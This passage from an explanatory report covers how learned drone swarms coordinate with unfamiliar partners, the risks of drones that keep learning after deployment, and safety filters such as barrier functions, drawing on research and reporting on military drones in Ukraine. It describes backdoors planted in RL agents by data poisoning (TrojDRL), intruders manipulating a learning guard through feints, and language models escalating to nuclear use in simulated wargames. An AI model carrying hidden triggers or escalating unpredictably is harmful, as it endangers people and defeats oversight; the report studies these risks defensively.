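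Zhang and colleagues report that role switching emerged in the third stage. Before then, the team always used three touches. In their detailed example, a "dump", the setter sends the ball straight over the net instead of raising it for the attacker, and the strategy network then makes the attacker hover. The example shows the setter taking over the attacker's job for one shot, but not drones freely exchanging roles. The strategy network still has separate outputs for a passer, a setter and an attacker.

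The three-against-three game exists only in simulation. But Zhang and colleagues tested some skills on one real drone with a badminton racket mounted on top, using motion capture to track the drone and a foam ball. The drone served successfully and, in another test, bumped the ball 29 times in a row.

The matches put teams from separate training runs against each other, but Zhang and colleagues do not report any team that mixed members from different runs. The win rates therefore don't measure how well a drone plays with unfamiliar teammates. One test would be to pair a setter from one run with an attacker from another. The attacker might well miss, because it learned to hit balls from a particular setter.

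### Training for unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without further training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes two groups of remedies: methods that avoid arbitrary conventions and methods that train agents with varied partners.

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, belongs to the first group. It trains an agent with a partner whose view of the world has been relabelled at random:

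$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)\right]$$

Each $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, such as swapping left and right in the corridor. A drone that always passes right then meets a left-passing partner half the time and scores 0.5. If the drone could take a slower detour that scores 0.9 whatever its partner does, Other-Play would select the detour. Without a detour, every policy scores 0.5, so Other-Play cannot make the corridor safe. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the task's symmetries in advance.

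Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play improved Hanabi scores between independently trained agents, but it does not remove all conventions. In three-player tests in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 out of 25 with partners from their own training run and 17.36 with partners from other runs. The gap was much smaller for the paper's own method, which discourages agents from reading private meanings into earlier moves.

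Wolski and colleagues tested whether software differences matter when everyone uses Other-Play. They made 22 versions that differed in details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight policies with each. After discarding 11 versions whose teams played poorly even in self-play, they paired the remaining policies in a cooperative game called Yokai. Partners from different versions averaged 4.85 points, compared with 4.89 for partners from separate runs of the same version. This is encouraging for manufacturers that agree on a training method. But the test covered only one game, and separate companies would probably differ in more than the details the researchers varied.

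*AT-Drone* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly in drones. Its learned pursuers join unfamiliar ones in a team of four to catch two or three evaders among obstacles. One group of unfamiliar partners contains "greedy" drones, which chase the nearest evader by a fixed rule, and another contains policies from separate self-play training. A third group mixes the two, according to the main text, but the appendix describes it as containing only learned policies.

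The methods in the table train learners with different partners. Population training uses a varied set of partners. HOLA-Drone V2 also uses a population but favours partners the learners do badly with, much as PFSP favours difficult opponents. HOLA-Drone V2 extends *HOLA-Drone* (2024), which trained one learner to join several unfamiliar drones. The figures are collision rates in per cent, averaged here over the four simulated layouts.

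| Training method | Greedy partners | Learned partners | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 46.4 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Population training | 43.5 | 37.2 | 35.4 |
| HOLA-Drone V2 | 39.7 | 29.0 | 27.7 |

Varied partners helped, but not always. In the hardest layout with greedy partners, HOLA-Drone V2 had a collision rate of 68 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for self-play. A collision meant coming within 20 centimetres of another drone or 10 centimetres of an obstacle, so unfamiliar teammates did not cause all of them. As a reference, Li and colleagues also trained policies specifically for each group of partners. The gap in success rate between these policies and the general methods widened as the task got harder, which suggests that unfamiliarity does reduce performance.

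In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, a drone works out how its teammates behave while flying with them. Its weights can stay fixed if its policy takes in a history of their movements. Li and colleagues tested such a policy with and without training it to predict its teammates' actions. The prediction training gave little or no benefit in the easier layouts and reduced success in the two hardest.

Li and colleagues then flew the policy on small Crazyflie drones in the hardest layout. The learned pursuers and their unfamiliar teammates surrounded three evaders and caught them one by one. The drones relied on motion capture and computers on the ground. The flight shows that mixed teams can work in a laboratory, but Li and colleagues do not give a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably they work.

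The simplest remedy for a known conflict is a shared rule. Claus and Boutilier mention communication and imposed conventions as alternatives to learning coordination. Pilots of crewed aircraft already follow such a convention when they approach each other head-on, by both turning right. A similar rule would solve the corridor problem if every drone followed it. Rules are harder to write for tactics, such as which drone should break off a chase. Communication has limits too, because a shared message format does not ensure that two policies respond to a message in the same way.

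### When the team changes

The most direct case of cross-play is drones from different manufacturers working together. Li and colleagues demonstrated mixed teams, but one laboratory built or trained all the partners, so it is an inference that commercial drones would have similar problems. Some of Geles and colleagues' racing drones avoided collisions well only with the rivals they had trained with, which is another reason for concern. By exchanging frozen policies through a shared simulator, manufacturers could test for these problems without revealing their training methods.

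A teammate may also be replaced or updated during a mission. Li and colleagues give backup drones as a reason for their work, but their experiments choose the partners at the start of an episode, so the risk during a mission is inferred rather than tested. Suppose operators update ten drones one at a time, and the update changes a passing convention. When half the drones have the update, 25 of the 45 pairs are mismatched. Updating all ten on the ground avoids this. Before a replacement drone joins a team, it should fly with the exact software versions its new teammates use.

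A compromised teammate can exploit the team's trust. In the climbing game, a partner that switches from $b_0$ to $b_1$ turns a reward of 11 into a loss of 30. If the team uses the safer actions $a_2$ and $b_2$, the partner can at worst reduce the reward from 5 to 0. Close coordination therefore gives a hostile member more to exploit, at least in this game. The research on hostile team members described earlier includes an attack on real robot swarms, but applying this argument to drones in flight is an inference. A drone could limit the damage by keeping a safe distance even when a teammate signals it to move closer.

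Human operators also learn conventions. Hu and colleagues report preliminary results in which Other-Play agents scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents did. But in the three-player tests in *Off-Belief Learning*, Other-Play agents averaged only 12.18 when their team included bots that imitate human players. Both results come from a card game, so applying them to drone operators is again an inference. An operator who has watched a swarm pass on the right for months will probably expect it to continue. If an update reverses the convention, the operator may steer a manually controlled drone into the swarm's path, even though the updated drones avoid each other perfectly.

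## What changes if drones keep adapting after deployment?

A fixed policy becomes outdated when the drones around it change, and in wartime they change quickly. Russian V2U attack drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, which gave defenders a signal to jam. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. A defence that relied on jamming that link would have stopped working within months. In *Teaching the humans in the loop*, Matlack and Gill (2026) likewise argue that drones now change too fast for operator training that produces "a static end user".

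Suppose an interceptor's policy catches 90 per cent of today's intruders, but only 30 per cent of those that use a new evasive manoeuvre. If a tenth of the intruders not yet using the manoeuvre adopt it each month, 47 per cent will use it after six months. The overall catch rate will then have fallen to 62 per cent, even though the policy still catches 90 per cent of the intruders that don't use the manoeuvre.

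This is a good argument for changing policies after deployment, but it doesn't show that drones should learn in flight, because slower ways of adapting leave time for testing.

### Four kinds of adaptation

In online learning, the drone changes its network's weights during or after each encounter, without waiting for an engineer:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g_t$ for the change that the latest experience suggests, and $\alpha$ for the size of the step.

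A drone can also adapt with fixed weights if its network has a memory. The memory $h$ changes with each observation $o$, and the action depends on the memory:

$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_\theta(h_t)$$

After an intruder has broken left three times, the memory $h$ holds different numbers, so the same policy may now cut off the left. Clearing the memory returns the drone to its original behaviour.

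Operators can instead retrain a fleet between missions by collecting recordings, training a new version of the model on the ground and loading it onto every drone. CSIS describes a Russian product called Mushtra-E that automates this cycle for image-recognition networks and comes in a version for units in the field. CSIS gives no example of its use in combat.

Finally, engineers can study the opponent and revise the software themselves, for example by adding a rule against a new manoeuvre. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands air defences in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, believes Russia works this way. He said the Russians look for their drones' mistakes so they can fix them, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

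The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Adaptation | Speed | Testing before use | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in flight | Seconds to minutes | Covers only the starting weights and the learning rule | Possible if the drone keeps its old weights and something triggers the switch |
| Memory with fixed weights | Fractions of a second | Possible, but must cover long sequences of encounters | Clear the memory |
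| Retraining between missions | Hours to weeks | Possible for every version | Reload the previous version |
| Engineers' revisions | Days to months | Possible for every version | Reload the previous version |

Testing is the main difficulty with online learning. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 failure-free flights, or more than eight hours of flying at ten seconds per flight. A drone that updated its weights once a minute would go through 500 versions in that time.

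A policy with memory may behave safely in its first encounter with an intruder but dangerously in its sixth, because the first five encounters changed its memory. Tests that clear the memory before each short episode would miss this.

Online learning works on real drones in a limited form. In *Neural-Fly* (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data and then let the drone adjust a small set of coefficients in flight. In wind-tunnel gusts of up to 12.1 metres per second, it followed its path more accurately than drones with standard adaptive controllers. Unlike wind, however, an intruder can respond to what the controller has learned.

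### What fielded swarms do

A drone that takes over a lost teammate's target responds to events, but it may follow the same rule on every flight. Reports of "adaptive" swarms often describe this kind of response. The table shows what sources report about three systems used in Ukraine.

| System | Scripted functions | Learned before flight | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Fallback plans for lost links and other failures | Object recognition | Confirms or selects targets |
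| Pasika | Flight to preset areas and keeping drones apart | No learned tactics reported | Sets the areas and picks targets |
| V2U | Order of attack, by one account | Image recognition | Launches the drone, and could fly early versions by hand |

Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, writes software that coordinates drones from different manufacturers. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say the software helps choose the best-placed drone based on its location, payload and chance of survival, while a person confirms the target. Alex Fink helps run Swarmer, so this is the company's own account. Fink and Westlake count more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but it is unclear how many used several drones at once. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, describes one combat group of a scout and two bombers, and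 tests with up to 25 drones.

Swarmer's founder, Serhiy Kupriyenko, told the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal (*Рои дронов*) that the drones organise themselves and that the system needs plans for a lost link, failed navigation or a weapon that does not go off. Drones running fixed software could organise themselves this way. In a company statement, Swarmer claims that data from its missions "informs its machine-learning models". If so, engineers may be using recordings to train later versions, but the claim isn't evidence that any drone learns in flight.

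The Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering makes more modest claims for its system, Pasika. The firm's founders call it neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller, according to *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Hambling, 2025). Pasika sends several drones to areas the operator has chosen and stops them from getting in each other's way. The operator then switches between their cameras and picks targets. Other companies supply the guidance that steers a drone into its target.

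The strongest claims are about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. CSIS reports that it runs YOLOv5, a trained image-recognition network, and selects targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) attributes the target-selection finding to Ukrainian military intelligence. The claims about swarming and training came from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered drones. He said in May 2025 that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2Us a day and using the flights to train their AI.

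Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that Beskrestnov's idea holds only if Russia recovers the drones or receives their data. Russia can do neither with an attack drone that has no modem and explodes on its target. CSIS also describes a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute, and engineers could use its recordings to retrain the drones between missions.

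iHLS, a defence-technology news site, credits the V2U with "adaptive learning" and weekly software updates. Neither claim has independent confirmation, and weekly updates would again be changes made on the ground. Better evidence comes from wreckage of the Molniya, a cheaper Russian drone with the same type of onboard computer. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that they could read the stored terrain images and the code listing which objects to attack, as DroneXL reports. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Molniya as a preprogrammed weapon trained in simulation. On this account, it learned before flight and followed a fixed policy afterwards.

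V2U coordination may be simpler still. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise each other by coloured wing markings, but calls this an inference. The Straits Times says the colours mark the order of attack, with each drone taking over if the one ahead misses. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack too early and draw its followers with it, so a scripted swarm can spread an error without any learning.

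The British Army's trial provides no evidence of online learning either. In September 2026 Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, reported eight weeks of experiments with eight drones and did not describe any that learned in use. Dstl expects an open architecture, which makes it easier for engineers to replace parts and software, to help the system adapt to new threats.

None of these sources documents online learning in a fielded swarm. It may exist, since armies keep such details secret, but public claims of adaptation do not prove that it does. Drone swarms themselves were still in testing in May 2026, according to Danylo Tsvok, who directs a Ukrainian military AI centre, as reported in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). The evidence for the risks of online learning in the rest of this section therefore comes from theory, simulation and other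 fields.

### How an opponent can teach a learner

Imagine a drone that guards a site with two entrances. It starts with an estimate of 0.5 that the next attack will come from the left. After each approach it moves its estimate 20 per cent of the way towards what it observed:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.2\,(o_t - p_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is 1 for an approach from the left and 0 for one from the right. An intruder feints from the left five times, turning back each time. The estimate rises to 0.60, 0.68, 0.74, 0.80 and finally 0.84 before the intruder attacks from the right.

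If the guard covers each side with a probability equal to its estimate for that side, it now covers the right only 16 per cent of the time, instead of 50. If it always covers the more likely side, a single feint is enough to make it leave the right uncovered. The guard also recovers slowly. After one real attack from the right, its estimate for the left is still 0.67, and it takes three to bring that below 0.5.

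Learning more slowly makes the guard harder to fool. If it learns in steps of 5 per cent, the intruder needs 22 feints to have the same effect. But if attackers switched to the left for good, the guard would also need 22 observations to catch up. The formula cannot distinguish a feint from a real change in tactics, because both produce the same observations.

A guard that covered each side half the time and never learned would be immune to feints, but it also couldn't exploit attackers who really do favour one side. Feints work whether a guard stores its estimate of which side attackers favour in its weights or its memory, so freezing the weights alone would not stop them.

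### Opponent shaping

An intruder can learn to do this by itself. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what another agent will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2018) introduced an influential method called LOLA. A LOLA learner improves its policy against the opponent's current policy, as an ordinary learner does, but also takes into account the opponent's next update.

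In the game $V = xy$ from the discussion of cycling, an ordinary pursuer changes $x$ according to the slope $y$. A LOLA pursuer expects the evader to change $y$ by $-\eta x$, where $\eta$ is the evader's step size. A larger $x$ provokes a larger response, so the pursuer's slope becomes $y - \eta x$. If the evader reasons the same way and both take steps of size $s$, the squared distance from equilibrium changes as follows:

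$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = \left[(1 - s\eta)^2 + s^2\right]\left(x_t^2 + y_t^2\right)$$

With $s = \eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 1 per cent per step, whereas it grew at that rate for ordinary learners with the same step size. Shaping can therefore stabilise a contest. It can also affect cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better if they cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners cooperated in this game, while ordinary learners mostly betrayed each other.

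The effect of shaping depends on who does it. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues showed in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2019) that LOLA learners can fail to settle because each expects the other to give way. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent by having it play through another learner's whole learning process many times. The agent learned to influence the other learner without knowing its update rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort ordinary learners by making cooperation worthwhile for them while keeping most of the benefit.

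These experiments used small games, and shaping would be harder for a drone intruder. An attacker facing a fixed policy can practise against one frozen copy. To practise shaping, it also needs a copy of the learning algorithm, and it has to restart the learner after each attempt. A fleet that has already learned from other encounters may also respond differently from the copy. But the intruder could perform the five feints without this practice, as long as it knew that the guard follows recent experience.

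### Poisoning the data

Data poisoning means corrupting the experience a system learns from. An attacker can alter the records, for instance by breaking into the computer that stores them, or stage events, such as the feints, that the drones record accurately.

Mushtra-E accepts only data from the user's own aircraft, and Fink and Westlake recommend verifying information before anyone uses it. Both precautions help against forged files but help less against staged scenes, because a trusted drone that films a decoy tank produces an authentic recording. The opponent appears in much of the data that a military drone collects, and so has many chances to influence it.

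In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in agents learning to play Atari video games by poisoning as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data. The agents played normally unless a small pattern on the screen triggered the behaviour. However, the attacker could alter both the images and the rewards during training. An intruder who can only fly past a drone's camera would have far less control.

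Wartime datasets are also too large for people to check in full. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage. The same tiny share of that footage would be 125 hours. British defence firms also plan to train swarm software on Ukrainian combat data, according to 24 Канал's *Британские автономные рои дронов готовят к войне с помощью базы данных*. Both projects train on recordings rather than in flight, so their engineers can at least test each version before release.

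### Losing behaviour that passed its tests

A drone that keeps learning can become unsafe even without an attacker. Suppose a drone stays one metre away from its teammates. Because collisions are rare, the drone learns from most flights that keeping this distance takes extra time, but not that it prevents collisions. If each update shortens the distance by 1 per cent, the change will be hard to notice, but after 50 updates the drones will fly 61 centimetres apart. This gradual change is called drift, and a test that compares each version only with the previous one may never detect it.

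Skills for handling rare emergencies are especially easy to forget. If a motor fails once in 10,000 flights and the drone learns from its last 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that those flights include no motor failure. The drone then gets no reward for keeping its emergency landing skill, so later updates can erase it, and the loss may go unnoticed until the next motor failure.

The designer of a fleet also has to choose whether the drones learn separately or together. Suppose that ten guards protect ten sites and an intruder makes its five feints at one site. If each guard learns only from its own experience, one is misled and the other nine keep their estimates at 0.5. If they pool their experience, all ten estimates rise to 0.84. Pooling lets the whole fleet learn quickly from one drone's encounter, but it also lets an intruder mislead every drone through that one.

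Learning separately limits this damage, but the drones gradually become different. Tests then no longer apply equally to all of them, and they may stop anticipating each other's moves, like the teammates from separate training runs described earlier. Identical software keeps the drones alike but exposes them to shared failures. iHLS reports that every drone using Nemyx, swarm software from the American company Auterion, runs the same engine on board.

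An incomplete update can be dangerous too. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth ran old code that sent a flood of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The case closely parallels a fleet in which one drone has missed an update, although Knight's servers did not learn.

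### Escalation between opposing fleets

When two autonomous fleets meet, each reacts to what it observes the other do. If each response to a threatening manoeuvre is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the manoeuvres are about six times as strong after ten responses. They fall to about a tenth of their original strength if each response is 20 per cent weaker. At one response a second, either change takes ten seconds.

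Mistaking a harmless turn for an attack can start the process. If one in 1,000 sharp turns towards a fleet starts an attack, and the fleet's software raises an alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless turns, only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real, because harmless turns are so much more common.

Learning can make these errors worse. If a fleet reacts aggressively to a harmless sharp turn, the other side may fire back. The fleet's records then show a sharp turn followed by an attack, so the false alarm looks like a correct warning. A fleet that learns from such records will raise the alarm more readily next time. The opposing fleet may learn the same thing from its own records.

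People would have little time to intervene. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. At 30 metres per second, the drone would cover that distance in about 17 seconds. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which an operator marked five points on a tank and five Auterion drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, which would take less than seven seconds at the same speed. That operator had already chosen the target, but when fleets react to each other, a person would have to judge a new situation within seconds. The Molniya wreckage had no radio antennas, so nobody could have called those drones back.

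Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss such feedback in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguish conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate between AI systems, and list seven risk factors, including destabilising dynamics. Their framework helps explain how two fleets could each pass tests alone and still be dangerous together. Because the report surveys many kinds of AI, engineers cannot use it to estimate how likely two drone fleets are to escalate.

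A wargame gives more specific evidence. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran a game in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This is the closest of the analogies because it involves military machines that act before their commanders can. But it was a single game, and its designers decided how the machines would behave.

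Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulated game, a single model ran eight countries, choosing actions such as negotiating, building up arms or attacking. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The result is relevant to software that advises commanders but has little bearing on a drone's flight policy, which makes dozens of decisions a second from positions and velocities and has no diplomatic options.

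Automated trading has produced fast feedback in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, an automated program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, at a rate based on recent trading volume and regardless of price. According to the US regulators' report, high-speed traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Fixed rules were enough to produce this feedback, and the regulators did not blame learning.

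The flash crash shows how quickly automated systems can amplify each other's actions, but it is a poor guide to how such an episode would end between hostile drone fleets. The exchange halted futures trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Two hostile fleets have no shared authority that can halt them both, and the damage from a collision or strike can't be reversed.

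## Which safeguards hold when other agents adapt?

An operator's safeguards restrain only its own drones, so each safeguard depends on an assumption about how other aircraft will behave. Agents that learn can change their behavior and make that assumption false. For example, a collision penalty works only if the agents a drone meets in flight resemble those it met in training. The strictest methods assume only that an opponent cannot exceed a stated speed and acceleration.

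### Penalties and cost limits

A penalty in the reward discourages collisions but doesn't forbid them. In *AttentionSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues (2025) trained two small drones with a penalty of 100 points for a collision. At each step without a collision, a drone earns $1/(d+0.001)$ points, where $d$ is its distance from the centre of the gate it is flying towards. If $d$ is in metres, a single step within 9 millimetres of the centre earns more than 100 points, enough to offset the collision penalty.

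Constrained learning replaces the price with a limit:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ is the expected safety cost, such as the number of collisions per flight, and $b$ is the limit. A common algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ points from the reward for each unit of cost and adjusts $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b)\}$$

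The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the price changes. The price rises while the drones exceed the limit and falls once they are below it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. With a limit of zero, the price can never fall, because the cost cannot be negative. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) notes that training with a zero limit is often unstable and ends in poor policies.

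The limit also applies only to an average. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per flight, and 2 per cent of the training opponents dive at the drone. If the drone collides in half of its flights against those opponents and in none of the others, its average is 0.01, which meets the limit. An intruder that learns to dive every time will then cause a collision in half of its flights. Population training adds more kinds of opponent to the average, but an intruder can still choose the kind that the drone handles worst.

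Even if the opponents never change, a limit of 0.01 allows ten collisions in every 1,000 flights. The limit also depends on reliable sensors. The MinMax attack described earlier used small sensor errors to raise the safety cost of teams trained under such limits.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter is a separate controller that checks each learned action before the drone carries it out, and changes the action if it would break a stated condition. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive while the drones are safe and zero at the limit of safety. For two drones, $h$ can be the distance between them minus the minimum separation. The filter requires

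$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

where $a$ sets how fast the drones may use up their remaining margin. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose. As long as the condition holds, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-at}$, so it never reaches zero.

If two drones are 5 metres apart, with a minimum separation of 1 metre and $a = 1$ per second, the margin $h$ is 4 metres, so they may close at up to 4 metres per second. When they are 3 metres apart, the permitted closing speed drops to 2 metres per second.

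In a common decentralised design, each drone takes responsibility for half of the condition. At 5 metres apart, each may approach at up to 2 metres per second. If the other drone approaches at 4 metres per second, their combined speed is 6 metres per second and the condition fails, even though the first drone has kept to its half. A fault or a different software version could cause this even if the other drone is not hostile.

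A drone could meet the whole condition by itself. If the other drone approached at 4 metres per second, the first would have to stop approaching as soon as it measured that speed. It would have to back away at 3 metres per second when the two were 2 metres apart, and at almost 4 metres per second near the minimum separation. This works only if the drone can retreat as fast as the other one approaches.

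Each drone must also be able to change speed quickly enough. Two drones that use the full allowance at 5 metres have to start slowing their approach at 4 metres per second squared. If their combined braking can reach only 3 metres per second squared, they cannot meet the filter's requirement. A smaller $a$ requires less braking, but with $a = 0.1$ the drones may close at only 0.4 metres per second from the same distance.

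*GCBF+* (2024) found this trade-off in simulation. With a cautious setting, hand-designed filters kept most drones safe, but many never reached their goals. With a bolder setting, the filters required more acceleration than the drones could produce, and collisions increased. The paper's own method trains a policy together with a neural network that represents $h$. In flight, each drone relies on all the others following that same policy.

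Zhang, So and colleagues introduced discrete graph PPO (DGPPO), which learns both the barrier and the policy without a model of how the agents move. The training has to avoid the averaging problem that affects cost limits. Let $C$ be the amount by which a state breaks the barrier condition, with a negative value meaning spare margin. If nine states have $C = -1$ and a tenth has $C = 5$, the average is −0.4, which looks safe although one state is not. DGPPO instead averages $\max\{0, C\}$, which gives 0.5 here and reaches zero only when practically no state breaks the condition. Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that reaching zero is hard in practice.

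Every barrier filter also needs to know where the aircraft are. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) address attacks that corrupt a drone's sensors. Their system works out which positions and motions are plausible given the readings, then looks for a safe action close to the intended one. They report successful tests on a real drone. The method protects the drone's knowledge of its own state, which is a different problem from predicting an opponent.

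### When several drones meet

A drone between two others may have to move right to avoid one and left to avoid the other, so it can avoid either one but not both. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three simulated air taxis. Each pair starts in a state from which those two could avoid each other, and all three try to keep clear, but they still come closer than the minimum separation.

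Airliners have a similar weakness. Choi and colleagues point out that airborne collision-avoidance systems assume a conflict involves no more than two aircraft. Air traffic planning normally makes this true, but it doesn't cover intruders.

*A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that makes the conditions less likely to conflict. It also uses slack variables, which let a filter break a condition, with a penalty, when it cannot meet them all. The filter can then always produce an action, but that action may be unsafe. In dense simulated traffic, the method found a permitted action more often than earlier filters and avoided collisions better. Zhong and colleagues also tested it on real drones.

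### Planning for the worst opponent

Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability finds the states from which a drone can stay safe whatever its opponent does. It gives each state $s$ a value $V(s)$, the smallest separation that the opponent can force if both sides fly as well as possible. In a version with discrete time steps, the calculation is

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\text{dist}(s),\; \max_{a_i}\,\min_{a_j}\, V(s')\right\}$$

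Here $\text{dist}(s)$ is the current distance, $a_i$ is the drone's action, $a_j$ is the opponent's, and $s'$ is the next state. A computer first sets $V(s)$ to $\text{dist}(s)$ for every state, then repeats the calculation for all states until the values stop changing. A state is safe if $V(s)$ is at least the minimum separation. A filter can leave the learned policy in control while $V$ is well above that minimum and take over before $V$ falls below it.

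This method suits opponents that learn because its formula contains no opponent policy. The calculation covers every sequence of actions an intruder can physically fly, so more training cannot help the intruder force a collision from a safe state. Faster motors might let it force one if they take it beyond the assumed limits. The guarantee also fails if the drone misjudges the intruder's position, or if the drone's own motors and delays differ from the model.

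Barrier functions can use the same principle. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) defines an "adversarial" barrier function, whose condition must hold for every disturbance within stated bounds.

The main drawback is the computation required. Choi and colleagues describe each air taxi by its two position coordinates, heading and speed, so the relative state of two air taxis has five dimensions. Computing the cooperative version of $V$, in which both try to avoid a collision, took up to an hour on one graphics card. Three air taxis need nine dimensions. With 50 grid points per dimension, the grid for three has 6.25 million times as many points as the grid for two, so at the same rate per point, an hour's calculation would take about 700 years.

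Choi and colleagues therefore compute values only for pairs and use both versions. Their analysis allows a drone to have one neighbour close enough to need its cooperation. All the others must be far enough away that they could not force a near-collision even by flying hostilely. For their small quadrotors, which had to stay at least half a metre apart, a distance of 1 metre was enough. During training, a drone loses points when two or more others are within that distance and moving closer. The learned policy is meant to prevent crowding, and the filter handles the most urgent pair. If three or more drones get close together anyway, the method does not guarantee their safety.

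In simulated air-taxi traffic, training with both a filter and a crowding penalty reduced near-collisions but did not eliminate them. With 16 vehicles on two crossing routes, near-collisions occurred in 0.056 per cent of recorded moments under this combined method, compared with 0.129 per cent when the policy was trained with the filter alone. A policy trained with neither had a rate of 0.058 per cent, but its trips took about 50 per cent longer than those under the combined method. Adding a filter to training can therefore make dense traffic more dangerous if the drones do not also learn to keep clear of each other.

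Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger problems, but the guarantee is weaker. *ConDR* (2026) uses such an approximation to decide when to override an ordinary controller. It compared its filter with others on four simulated systems, and its own had the lowest collision rate on each, sometimes zero. Two of the systems included an adversary that either chased the evader by a fixed rule or took the worst-case actions computed from a separate learned model. All the filters faced the same adversary, so none was tested against an adversary trained to find that filter's errors. The two largest systems, a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a group of vehicles with nine, had no adversary.

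### How much have drone tests shown?

The drone experiments mostly test safeguards among agents that are trying to avoid each other. A safeguard's success among cooperative drones is weak evidence that it would work against a hostile one, so the table shows the other agents in each test.

| Method | Other agents | Grade of evidence | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSwarm | Static obstacles | Simulation and laboratory flight | 30 simulated runs, 5 real flights |
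| AttentionSwarm | One cooperative drone, obstacles on a scripted path or static | Mainly simulation | 15 racing runs |
| DGPPO | Cooperative agents | Simulation | 3 to 7 agents |
| GCBF+ | Cooperative drones, one obstacle moved by hand | Simulation and laboratory flight | Up to 8 real drones |
| Choi and colleagues | Cooperative drones | Simulation and laboratory flight | 3 real drones |
| ConDR | Scripted and worst-case adversaries in two of four systems | Simulation | 400 starting states per training run |

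In *SafeSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Osipenko and colleagues (2025) trained drones to land among obstacles. They penalised collisions and fast flight near obstacles in the reward, and added a learned barrier network. In simulation, the drones landed successfully in 95 per cent of attempts on a fixed platform and 80 per cent on a moving one. For an earlier system without the barrier, the rates were 92 and 75 per cent, but it landed four to five seconds sooner.

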